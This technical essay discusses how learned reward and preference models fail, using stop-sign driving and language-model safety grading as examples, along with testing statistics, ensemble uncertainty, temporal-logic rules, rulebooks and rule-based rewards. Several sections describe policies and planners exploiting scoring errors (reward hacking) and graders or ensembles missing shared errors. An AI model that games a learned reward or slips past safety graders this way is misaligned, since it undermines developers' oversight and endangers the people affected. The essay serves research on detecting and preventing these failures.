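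| Pairs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Violations at that rate, for a car that faces the choice ten times a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | One every 1.7 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | One every 10 days |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | One every 100 days |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | One every 1,000 days |

Showing a rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 pairs without a failure. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4,740.

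These figures assume independent pairs. Three thousand pairs made by slightly varying the speed and braking at sixty junctions may contain little more information than sixty pairs, for which the limit is 4.9%. The final measurement also needs pairs that played no part in choosing the model. A model with a failure rate of 5.8% has a 5% chance of a perfect score on fifty pairs. If an engineer tries fourteen such models, each on fresh pairs, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 51%.

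### Designing a harder test

Even with independent pairs, the limit holds only for violations from the same source and in the same proportions as those in the test. Suppose 2% of the violations a planner proposes are stops with the car's nose in the pedestrian crossing, the test contains none of these, and the model accepts them all. The model can then pass 3,000 test pairs and still accept at least 2% of the planner's violations in use. More test pairs of the same kinds would not reveal the problem. For language models, Lukas gives the extreme example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space, which hardly any training or test set would contain.

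The most direct remedy is to hold out whole kinds of violation, as the previous section suggested. But the sample size for judging how the model treats new kinds is the number of kinds held out, not the number of pairs. If an engineer holds out five kinds in turn and the model rejects all of them, the zero-failure formula with n = 5 gives an upper bound of 45% on the share of new kinds the model would accept. This bound assumes that the five kinds are a random sample of all possible kinds, but an engineer can only hold out kinds that someone has thought of.

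The test should vary the severity of each kind of violation. For rolling stops, the engineer can vary the lowest speed from 0.15 to 5 metres per second and plot the rejection rate against it. The test should also include the hard pairs described earlier, in which the compliant drive is an abrupt stop or a long wait. Some violations should come from a second source, such as another simulator or a closed road, because the model may have learned to recognise the first simulator.

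Combining four kinds, three levels of severity, two levels of comfort and two sources gives 48 groups. With 60 pairs in each, the test has 2,880 pairs. If the model makes no mistakes on them, the engineer can be 95% confident that its average failure rate over the groups is at most 0.10%, or that its rate in any one group, considered alone, is at most 4.9%. For all 48 groups at once, the limit rises to 10.8%. The group limits matter more than the average because a planner that looks for high scores will tend to propose violations from whichever group the model judges worst.

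### Choosing among many candidates

A rejection rate describes one pair at a time, but a planner may compare many candidates at every stop sign. Suppose that 1% of violating candidates outrank the best full stop available, and that the planner considers 100 violating candidates. If these are independent, the chance that at least one of them wins is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

so a car whose preference model has a rejection rate of 99% would run most stop signs. To bring the chance down to 1% per stop sign, the share of violating candidates that outrank the full stop must fall to about 0.01%. Showing that takes nearly 30,000 pairs without a failure.

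The 63% can be too high because it assumes independence. If the 100 candidates are almost identical rolling stops, the model ranks either all or none of them above the full stop, and the chance that any outranks it is close to 1%. Every candidate is also compared with the same full stop. At a junction where only an abrupt stop is possible, many violations may outrank it, while none does at other junctions. Failures would then be rarer overall but concentrated at a few junctions.

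The 63% can also be too low. If a planner spreads its candidates widely, exactly one in every 100 could outrank the full stop at every junction. The average would still be 1%, but a violation would always win. The 1% may also be an underestimate, since it comes from test violations that nobody selected for their scores, whereas many planners keep adjusting a plan to raise its score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy trained against a learned model of its environment can find and exploit the model's blind spots.

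An engineer can run the complete planner and count how often its final choice breaks the rule. This test is slower, but it measures the failure rate that matters on the road and does not require guessing whether candidates are independent. Each decision counts as one test case, and the zero-failure formula applies if the junctions are chosen independently.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a bound that doesn't need independent candidates either. They assume that scoring errors average zero over the candidates, apart from an offset that all candidates share, and that large errors are no more common than a bell curve with variance v would allow. Choosing the highest-scoring of K candidates then costs, on average, at most

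2√(2v ln K)

in true quality compared with choosing the best one. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound is 2.1 points for 10 candidates, 3.0 for 100 and 4.3 for 10,000. The growth is slow, but a rare violation that the model overrates by a large margin can break the assumption about large errors. If the planner adapts its candidates to earlier scores, the assumptions must also hold at every step, which is doubtful when it is searching for overrated plans.

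### Low average error and bad policies

Training a policy on the scores is a stronger form of selection, because training can favour any behaviour that the policy is able to produce. Lukas Fluri and colleagues study this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, the 2025 paper behind the worst-case result mentioned in the section on causes. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned reward, and D the distribution of situations s and actions a in the training data. The paper calls D safe, for a permitted error ε and a permitted loss L, if every learned reward that satisfies

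E_D |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| / range(R) ≤ ε

leads only to optimal policies with a regret below L. Regret is the share of achievable true reward that a policy gives up, from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

Whether D is safe depends on how well it covers the possible behaviours. If every action in every situation has a positive probability under D, some permitted error is small enough to make D safe. The paper proves that it is enough to have

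ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × range(J)/range(R) × min D(s, a) × L

where γ is the discount applied to later rewards, J is a policy's total discounted reward, and min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest combination of situation and action. The condition is tight to within a factor of √2. Since (1 − γ) × range(J)/range(R) is never more than 1, the rarest combination dominates. If it makes up a millionth of the data and the engineer will accept a regret of 0.1, the formula requires an average error below 0.00000007 of the reward's range.

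For a fixed ε, D is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and the situations and actions it visits make up less than ε of the data. Suppose the engineer accepts an average error of 0.1% of the range, and rolling stops make up 0.05% of the data. A learned reward can be exactly right about every full stop, give every rolling stop the highest possible score, and still have an average error of at most 0.05%. A policy trained on that reward would roll through stop signs. If rolling stops made up 5% of the data, the model could overrate them by at most 2% of the range on average under the same error limit. But it could still badly overrate a rare kind of rolling stop, such as creeping over the line at night.

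In some settings no dataset is good enough. If there are 1,000 bad policies whose behaviours never overlap, then in any dataset at least one of them accounts for no more than 0.1% of the data. Lukas argues that language models may be one of these settings, because a harmful answer can take so many forms.

Developers often try to limit the damage by penalising a policy for moving away from the original model. The paper proves that this penalty also fails to guarantee safety when training uses comparisons between the original model's own answers. The proof assumes that, for every prompt, the original model gives some bad answer a positive but sufficiently small probability. The researchers acknowledge that deep learning usually does better than these worst-case results. The results are most useful for choosing what to test, which is bad behaviour that is rare in the training data but easy for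 the policy to produce.

The strength of the penalty still matters a great deal. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, in the ideal case, such training multiplies each behaviour's original probability by exp(r/λ), where r is the score and λ is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a policy originally makes rolling stops 1% of the time, and the reward model scores them 1 point above full stops. The share of rolling stops rises to 2.7% with λ = 1 and to 60% with λ = 0.2. The effect of a scoring error therefore grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

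### Disagreement as a warning

An engineer who can't prove that failures are rare can try to detect them as they happen. The usual method is to run an ensemble of differently trained copies of the model while the car drives. If their outputs for a plan conflict, the car makes an ordinary full stop instead of following it.

Whether ensemble disagreement reveals uncertainty about violations missing from the training data can depend on the members' starting weights. Safe-only training doesn't change a linear model's violation weight, so if that weight starts at zero in every member, they all score the comfortable rolling stop higher. Starting it at different random values makes the members disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, includes an ensemble that keeps its members different by penalising each one for moving away from its random starting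 weights.

*RewardUQ* also tests a Bayesian linear model, which calculates its uncertainty u about a behaviour with features z as

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), with H = Σ ddᵀ + λI

where d is the difference in features within a training pair, the sum runs over all pairs, I is the identity matrix, and λ is here the strength of a penalty on large weights. A violation feature that never differs within a pair adds nothing to the sum, so a violation contributes an uncertainty of 1/√λ, or 10 points if λ is 0.01. In contrast, 10,000 pairs that differ by 0.5 in comfort alone reduce the uncertainty per unit of comfort to 0.02 points. This method would therefore give a clear warning about the rolling stop. But it would give none in the earlier waiting-time example, because the data there pin down the weight on waiting time very precisely.

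No method in *RewardUQ* was best in every setting. Gains from larger models diminished, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They count "confident false" predictions, in which a model ranks a pair wrongly and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap. An engineer could report this count for pairs of one safe and one rule-violating response, because a warning triggered by overlapping ranges would miss all of these errors.

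#### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size for each of three tasks, using five different pretraining runs. The largest models for judging helpfulness averaged 69.2% accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of sixteen answers, they disagreed more than half the time. This diversity made ensembles useful. A larger reward model preferred summaries picked by a single model to ordinary summaries 85.3% of the time, and preferred those picked by an ensemble of models with different pretraining 90% of the time.

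The ensembles did not correct errors that their members shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After the policy was trained on the ensemble's scores, roughly half of its answers were lists, and the same happened with the scores of three of the five members. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. In their evaluation, a separate language model that had not been trained on the preference data detected more of this damage than the larger reward model trained on the same data.

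Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each of J models has an error c + uⱼ, where c is shared and uⱼ is its own. If these parts are independent,

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Averaging reduces only the second part of the error, and disagreement between members doesn't depend on the shared error c. The members can all overrate rolling stops by 3 points and still agree perfectly. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation using only the members' scores can identify the shared error without further assumptions. The engineer needs outside evidence, such as labels from the traffic code.

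Recent measurements suggest that shared errors are common. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models acting as judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, making them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never make the panel equivalent to more than 2.6 independent judges. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They also tried to certify a limit on selection errors for mathematics problems, but with 80 pairs of answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful limit would need about 100,000 pairs.

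Studies of world models in 2026 found that disagreement became less informative away from the training data. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.68 for behaviour like that in training and 0.03 for random actions. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that disagreement detected the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80 one step ahead on familiar data, but ranked errors less well over longer predictions. The size of the stated uncertainty can also be wrong. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), the ranges given by an ensemble of independently trained robot models should have contained the true value 68% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time at a hundred steps ahead. None of these studies tested preference models, but an engineer has little reason to expect disagreement between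 preference models to be more reliable on unfamiliar violations.

Adding a measure of distance from the training data, which a one-class detector could provide, may help. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* found that combining disagreement with such a measure ranked errors better than disagreement alone. The engineer should then test the warning on the held-out violations that the preference model ranks too high and count how many trigger it. If there are only twenty and the warning catches them all, it could still miss up to 14% of such failures.

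## Enforcing the rule outside the learned preferences

If an engineer can write a rule down precisely, a program can check each plan against it, and the preference model does not have to learn it. People's comparisons are then needed only to rank the plans that pass. The simplest arrangement is a filter like the separate cost model described earlier, but with a program instead of a learned model deciding which plans to reject.

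Karagulle and colleagues instead build the rule into the score. Compliant behaviour gets a positive score and a violation gets a negative one, and learning can change the size of a score but never its sign.

### The stop-sign rule as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) builds rules from conditions on measured quantities, such as v ≥ 0, and joins them with "and", "or", "not", "always" and "eventually". Let v be the car's speed and d the distance left to the stop line. The stop-sign rule is then

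eventually always (d ≥ 0 and v = 0), and always (v ≥ 0)

"Eventually always" means from some moment until the end, so the recording has to stop while the car is still waiting at the line.

The satisfaction score follows the structure of the formula:

| Part of the rule | Score |
|---|---|
| A condition f ≥ 0 | The value of f |
| Not A | The score of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The lower of the two scores |
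| A or B | The higher of the two scores |
| Always A | The lowest score of A at any moment |
| Eventually A | The highest score of A at any moment |

A total of exactly zero leaves open whether the behaviour satisfies the rule.

### Weights that express taste

Weighted STL multiplies the score of each part, and of each moment, by a positive weight before taking the minimum or maximum. The weights determine which parts and moments matter most to the final score, so changing them can change the ranking of compliant drives.

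Karagulle and colleagues illustrate this with two signals, a and b, recorded at four moments. The rule is that there must be at least one moment when a is at most zero and b is at least zero. The condition on a has a weight of 1, and the condition on b has a weight of 2.

| Moment | a | b | Unweighted score | Score with weighted conditions | Weight of the moment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
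| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

"Eventually" takes the highest value in the column, so the score is 2 without weights and 6 with them. The third moment now determines the result instead of the fourth.

No choice of weights can give a violation a positive score, because the weighted and unweighted versions of STL always agree on the sign. Both versions give each individual condition the same score, and multiplying a score by a positive weight does not change its sign. A minimum is positive if all its scores are positive and negative if any is negative, so its sign depends only on theirs. The same is true of a maximum, with the roles reversed, and "not" flips the sign in both versions. The signs therefore match at every step from the individual conditions to the whole formula. A negative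 weighted total means a violation, just as a negative unweighted total does.

Suppose a and b are both 1 at all four moments, which breaks the rule. The unweighted score is −1. The weights above raise it to −0.3, and smaller weights could bring it closer to zero, but they can never make it positive like the score of a compliant signal. The weights must be strictly positive, because a weight of zero would turn any score into zero. The paper's proof wrongly ends with a claim about all non-negative weights.

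### Fitting the weights to people's choices

Fitting looks for weights that give the preferred drive the higher score in as many pairs as possible. Multiplying all the outermost weights by the same number leaves every ranking unchanged, and Karagulle and colleagues use this to prove that weights no larger than 1 are enough. Their simplest method draws 1,000 random sets of weights from that range and picks the one that best fits the training pairs.

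On unseen safe-safe pairs, this method averaged 77.0% accuracy at the stop sign, about the same as both baselines. At the pedestrian crossing it averaged 91.4%, roughly three points higher than the baselines. A version that adjusted the weights step by step reached 72.4% at the stop sign and was too slow to converge at the crossing. In this small study, the guarantee therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy.

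Weights cannot capture every preference, however. If the formula contains no "not", a compliant drive that scores at least as high as another on every condition at every moment also scores at least as high overall, whatever the weights. Suppose two cars halt at the same moment, one 3 metres before the line and the other 1 metre before it, and the first was further back throughout. Leaving aside the condition about rolling backwards, the first car never scores lower, so no weights can rank the second car higher, as a passenger who likes to stop close to the line would. Adding "and d ≤ 2" to the formula would not help, because a legal stop at 3 metres would then count as a violation. *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* (2026) examines which rankings weighted formulas can represent.

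#### Searching for the best weights

Random sampling can also miss better weights. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) turned the search into a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver that runs to completion can prove that no better answer exists.

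Weights at different levels of a formula multiply each other, and this nonlinearity was the obstacle. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, but negative numbers have no logarithm. The method therefore first removes every part of the calculation that cannot affect the result. In the table above, moment 1 has a negative score and other moments have positive ones, so moment 1 can never supply the maximum, whatever its weight. The remaining scores are all positive for a compliant signal and all negative for a violation. For a violation, the method takes logarithms of the scores' absolute values and swaps minimum and maximum.

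The researchers first tried the method on a simulated robot that had to visit one of two regions and then a third without entering a forbidden area. They constructed three sets of answers to the same five comparisons: an original set, a copy with one answer flipped, and a copy with all answers flipped. Each set led to a different path. This shows that the method responds to small changes in preferences, but the answers did not come from real people.

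The second test used Formula 1 races at Monza. The formula described a good race in terms of starting position, laps completed, lap times, pit stops and the gap to the car in front. The researchers fitted its weights to the results of the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races, then used data recorded during the 2025 race to predict its final order. The table gives the share of car pairs that each method ordered correctly.

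| Cars included | Lap times in the formula | Random sampling, training and test | Linear programme, training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishers only | Yes | 86.7% and 82.5% | 92.9% and 81.7% |
| All | Yes | 81.2% and 78.8% | 85.3% and 85.3% |
| Finishers only | No | 86.7% and 82.5% | 93.9% and 81.7% |
| All | No | 81.3% and 78.9% | 90.2% and 64.7% |

The linear programme always fitted the training races better, but it beat the average random search on the test race in only one of the four cases. In the last row it overfitted badly. A single test race is weak evidence of which method predicts better in general. The researchers stopped the solver after four hours, so even the training results may not be the best possible. Karagulle and colleagues (2025) add that the method depends on experts who can write suitable formulas.

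### What the guarantee covers

If the formula is wrong, the guarantee is wrong too. As printed, the stop-sign formula of Karagulle and colleagues requires x − x_stop ≥ 0, where x is the car's position. In their pedestrian-crossing formula, x − x_cross ≤ 0 means that the car has not yet reached the crosswalk. If x increases in the direction of travel in both formulas, the stop-sign formula requires the car to stop beyond the sign. This is probably a misprint or a difference in coordinates, but a controller built on a formula with that mistake would reliably stop the car in the wrong place. The formula also doesn't require the car to give way to cross traffic, so a car could satisfy it and still cause a crash when it pulls away.

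The guarantee also depends on the sensors. The crossing formula includes a signal that is true while a pedestrian is present. If the camera misses the pedestrian, the signal is false and the rule imposes no requirement, so driving through at full speed gets the highest possible score. If the car scores a planned trajectory, the guarantee applies only to the plan, and a car that planned a perfect stop may still slide over the line on ice.

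Scores of exactly zero need the workaround described earlier, a variable that is plus infinity only when the car is stationary. Measured speed is rarely exactly zero, so the engineer has to count speeds below, say, 0.1 metres per second as stationary, and a car creeping at 0.08 then passes. The workaround also gives every car that fails to stop a score of minus infinity, so a car that creeps over the line ranks no higher than one that crosses it at full speed.

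Smoothing the formula can weaken the guarantee further. Methods that adjust weights step by step need a smooth substitute for the minimum, and a common one is the weighted average

Σ aᵢ exp(−βaᵢ) / Σ exp(−βaᵢ)

where the aᵢ are the scores and β controls how closely the average follows the lowest of them. Suppose a car violates one condition with a score of −0.1 and satisfies another with a score of 10. With β = 10 the result is −0.1, as it should be, but with β = 0.1 it is 2.6, so the violation looks compliant. Karagulle and colleagues used an enormous β of 10¹⁰ and warn that lowering it to speed up convergence may compromise soundness. An engineer can avoid the problem by using the smooth version only to find the weights and the exact minimum to score plans.

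The method also overrides a passenger who wants to break the rule. If a passenger prefers a rolling stop to a full stop, no weights can reproduce that preference, so the method leaves that pair unmatched and fits as many of the others as it can. The engineer wants this for a traffic law, but it is a drawback when the formula doesn't suit the situation, for example when a police officer waves the car through the junction.

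### When every option breaks a rule

A filter cannot choose a plan when every available plan breaks some rule. If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, for example, a self-driving car may have to cross a solid line or wait indefinitely. The company nuTonomy handled such conflicts with rulebooks, which *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes as sets of rules ordered by priority.

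Each rule in a rulebook is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. A speed rule might multiply the time spent above the limit by the largest excess, and a collision rule might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. When the rules are ranked in a single order of priority, the car compares two plans by the most important rule on which they differ. If the car can't stop in time before an obstacle, it crosses a double line, because avoiding collisions has priority over lane markings. No plan counts as infeasible, so the car can always pick the least bad one.

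A passenger's taste can be the lowest-priority rule in the rulebook. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explicitly allows a rule to represent comfort or user preference. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others never reverses a strict preference already in the rulebook. Fully compliant plans all score zero on every higher rule, so they tie, and only the passenger's taste decides among them. A learned preference in the lowest position can take any form, which also solves the problem of the passenger who likes to stop close to the line.

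Censi and colleagues conclude that a car can learn lower-priority rules from data "without ever compromising safety, not even with adversarial data". That is true only if the data cannot change anything that safety depends on. Their example of what the car could learn is the minimum clearance from an obstacle, which itself looks like a safety setting.

#### Turning priorities into one number

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) apply strict priorities to STL rules. In their main example, a car approaching a broken-down vehicle must, in order of priority, avoid a collision, make progress and stay in the lane. They grade each violation by level, where zero means compliance.

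| Trajectory | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane without passing | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The total is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. In this weighted sum, unlike those in which comfort could outweigh a violation, progress and lane-keeping cannot outweigh a collision. Progress has at most six levels and lane-keeping at most three, so together they add at most 27, which is less than the 32 for a collision.

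The levels also prevent trivial differences from deciding the outcome. With exact measurements, a plan with violations of 3.005 on the more important rule and 100 on the less important one would beat a plan with violations of 3.006 and 2, because it is better by 0.001 on the more important rule. Grouping similar violations into one level avoids this, although it can hide differences that matter. Only full compliance counts as level zero, so a rolling stop can never tie with a full stop on the stop-sign rule.

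#### Choosing the order

Someone still has to choose the priorities, and reasonable people may disagree about them. In another example from Censi and colleagues, a car can either hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Under their rulebook, the car hits the object, because avoiding collisions that would be its fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause. This order limits liability, which is not always the same as limiting harm. Ideally, the researchers would like national regulations, based on public debate, to set the priorities.

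The order of the rules may also depend on the circumstances. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may take priority over driving on the correct side of the road. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), a rulebook may also leave some pairs of rules unranked, such as protecting property and protecting animals. The planner then needs some other way to choose between them.

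Halder and colleagues add a check on deliberate violations. The car first looks for a plan that satisfies every rule and considers breaking a rule only if it finds no such plan. A human operator or an automated verification system should then approve the manoeuvre. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Grading answers against a written policy

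Many traffic rules can be written as formulas because they concern positions, speeds and signals. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists formal versions of German highway rules and of right-of-way rules at intersections. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether an answer helps someone build a weapon. Language model developers therefore write their policies in ordinary language and use another language model to judge whether an answer follows those policies.

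Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) described an early version of this approach in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They started with a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons that contained no unsafe requests. When they tested it on requests that called for a refusal, its scores did not separate good refusals from answers with forbidden content.

They then divided the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses" and "is judgmental". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and training uses the reward

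total reward = helpfulness score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

The researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt, then fitted the weights wᵢ to rank those answers correctly. For a request that the model should refuse, the four could be a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the grader's instructions.

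They compared this with adding human safety comparisons to the reward model's training data. Their first attempt at that produced a model that refused every harmless request in the evaluation, because too few of the comparisons showed a refusal losing. They corrected the data and trained again. In a blind human evaluation, the final models performed as follows:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
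|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Rule-based rewards gave the best balance between safety and helpfulness, although the model trained on human comparisons was the safest. The evaluation included only 70 requests that called for firm refusal, so it could easily miss rare failures. The reward also sums the helpfulness score and the penalty for forbidden content, so a high enough helpfulness score can still outweigh the penalty.

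A later method at OpenAI replaced the sum with a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 with the reward

r = h × s

where h is a helpfulness score and s measures how well the answer follows the written policy, both between 0 and 1. An answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. But a borderline answer can still win. With h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 it earns 0.45, more than the 0.4 for a fully safe refusal with h = 0.4.

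In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of answers from a model trained this way as safe, compared with 87% for a model trained to either comply or refuse. They also found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so some of the remaining 10% may have followed it. Yuan and colleagues also graded answers on biological risks and found that 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of those from the older model o3, although the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

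#### Errors by the grader

A written policy states the rule, but a learned grader still determines whether an answer breaks it, so it can miss unfamiliar violations just as a preference model can. If the grader gives a very helpful answer that breaks the rule a safety score of 1, multiplying safety by helpfulness gives that answer a higher reward than any refusal. A program that reads a car's speed can also be wrong, but its errors are easier to trace to a sensor or a line of the formula.

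Mu and colleagues tested their graders on the hand-labelled answers and found that average accuracy on individual statements rose from 43.8% for the smallest grader to 93.6% for the largest. At 93.6% accuracy, a grader whose errors are independent would judge all five statements in a set of five correctly only 72% of the time.

Graders can also disagree about the same model. On a set of unsafe requests from real conversations, Mu and colleagues used three automated graders to judge the model trained only for helpfulness. The share of answers rated safe was 69% with their own grader, 74% with OpenAI's moderation model and 86% with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. The three may apply different policies, which would explain part of the gap. For the model trained with rule-based rewards, all three figures were between 95% and 96%. This closer agreement is reassuring, but the graders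 could all miss the same unsafe answers, so people still need to check a sample of the answers that all three accept.
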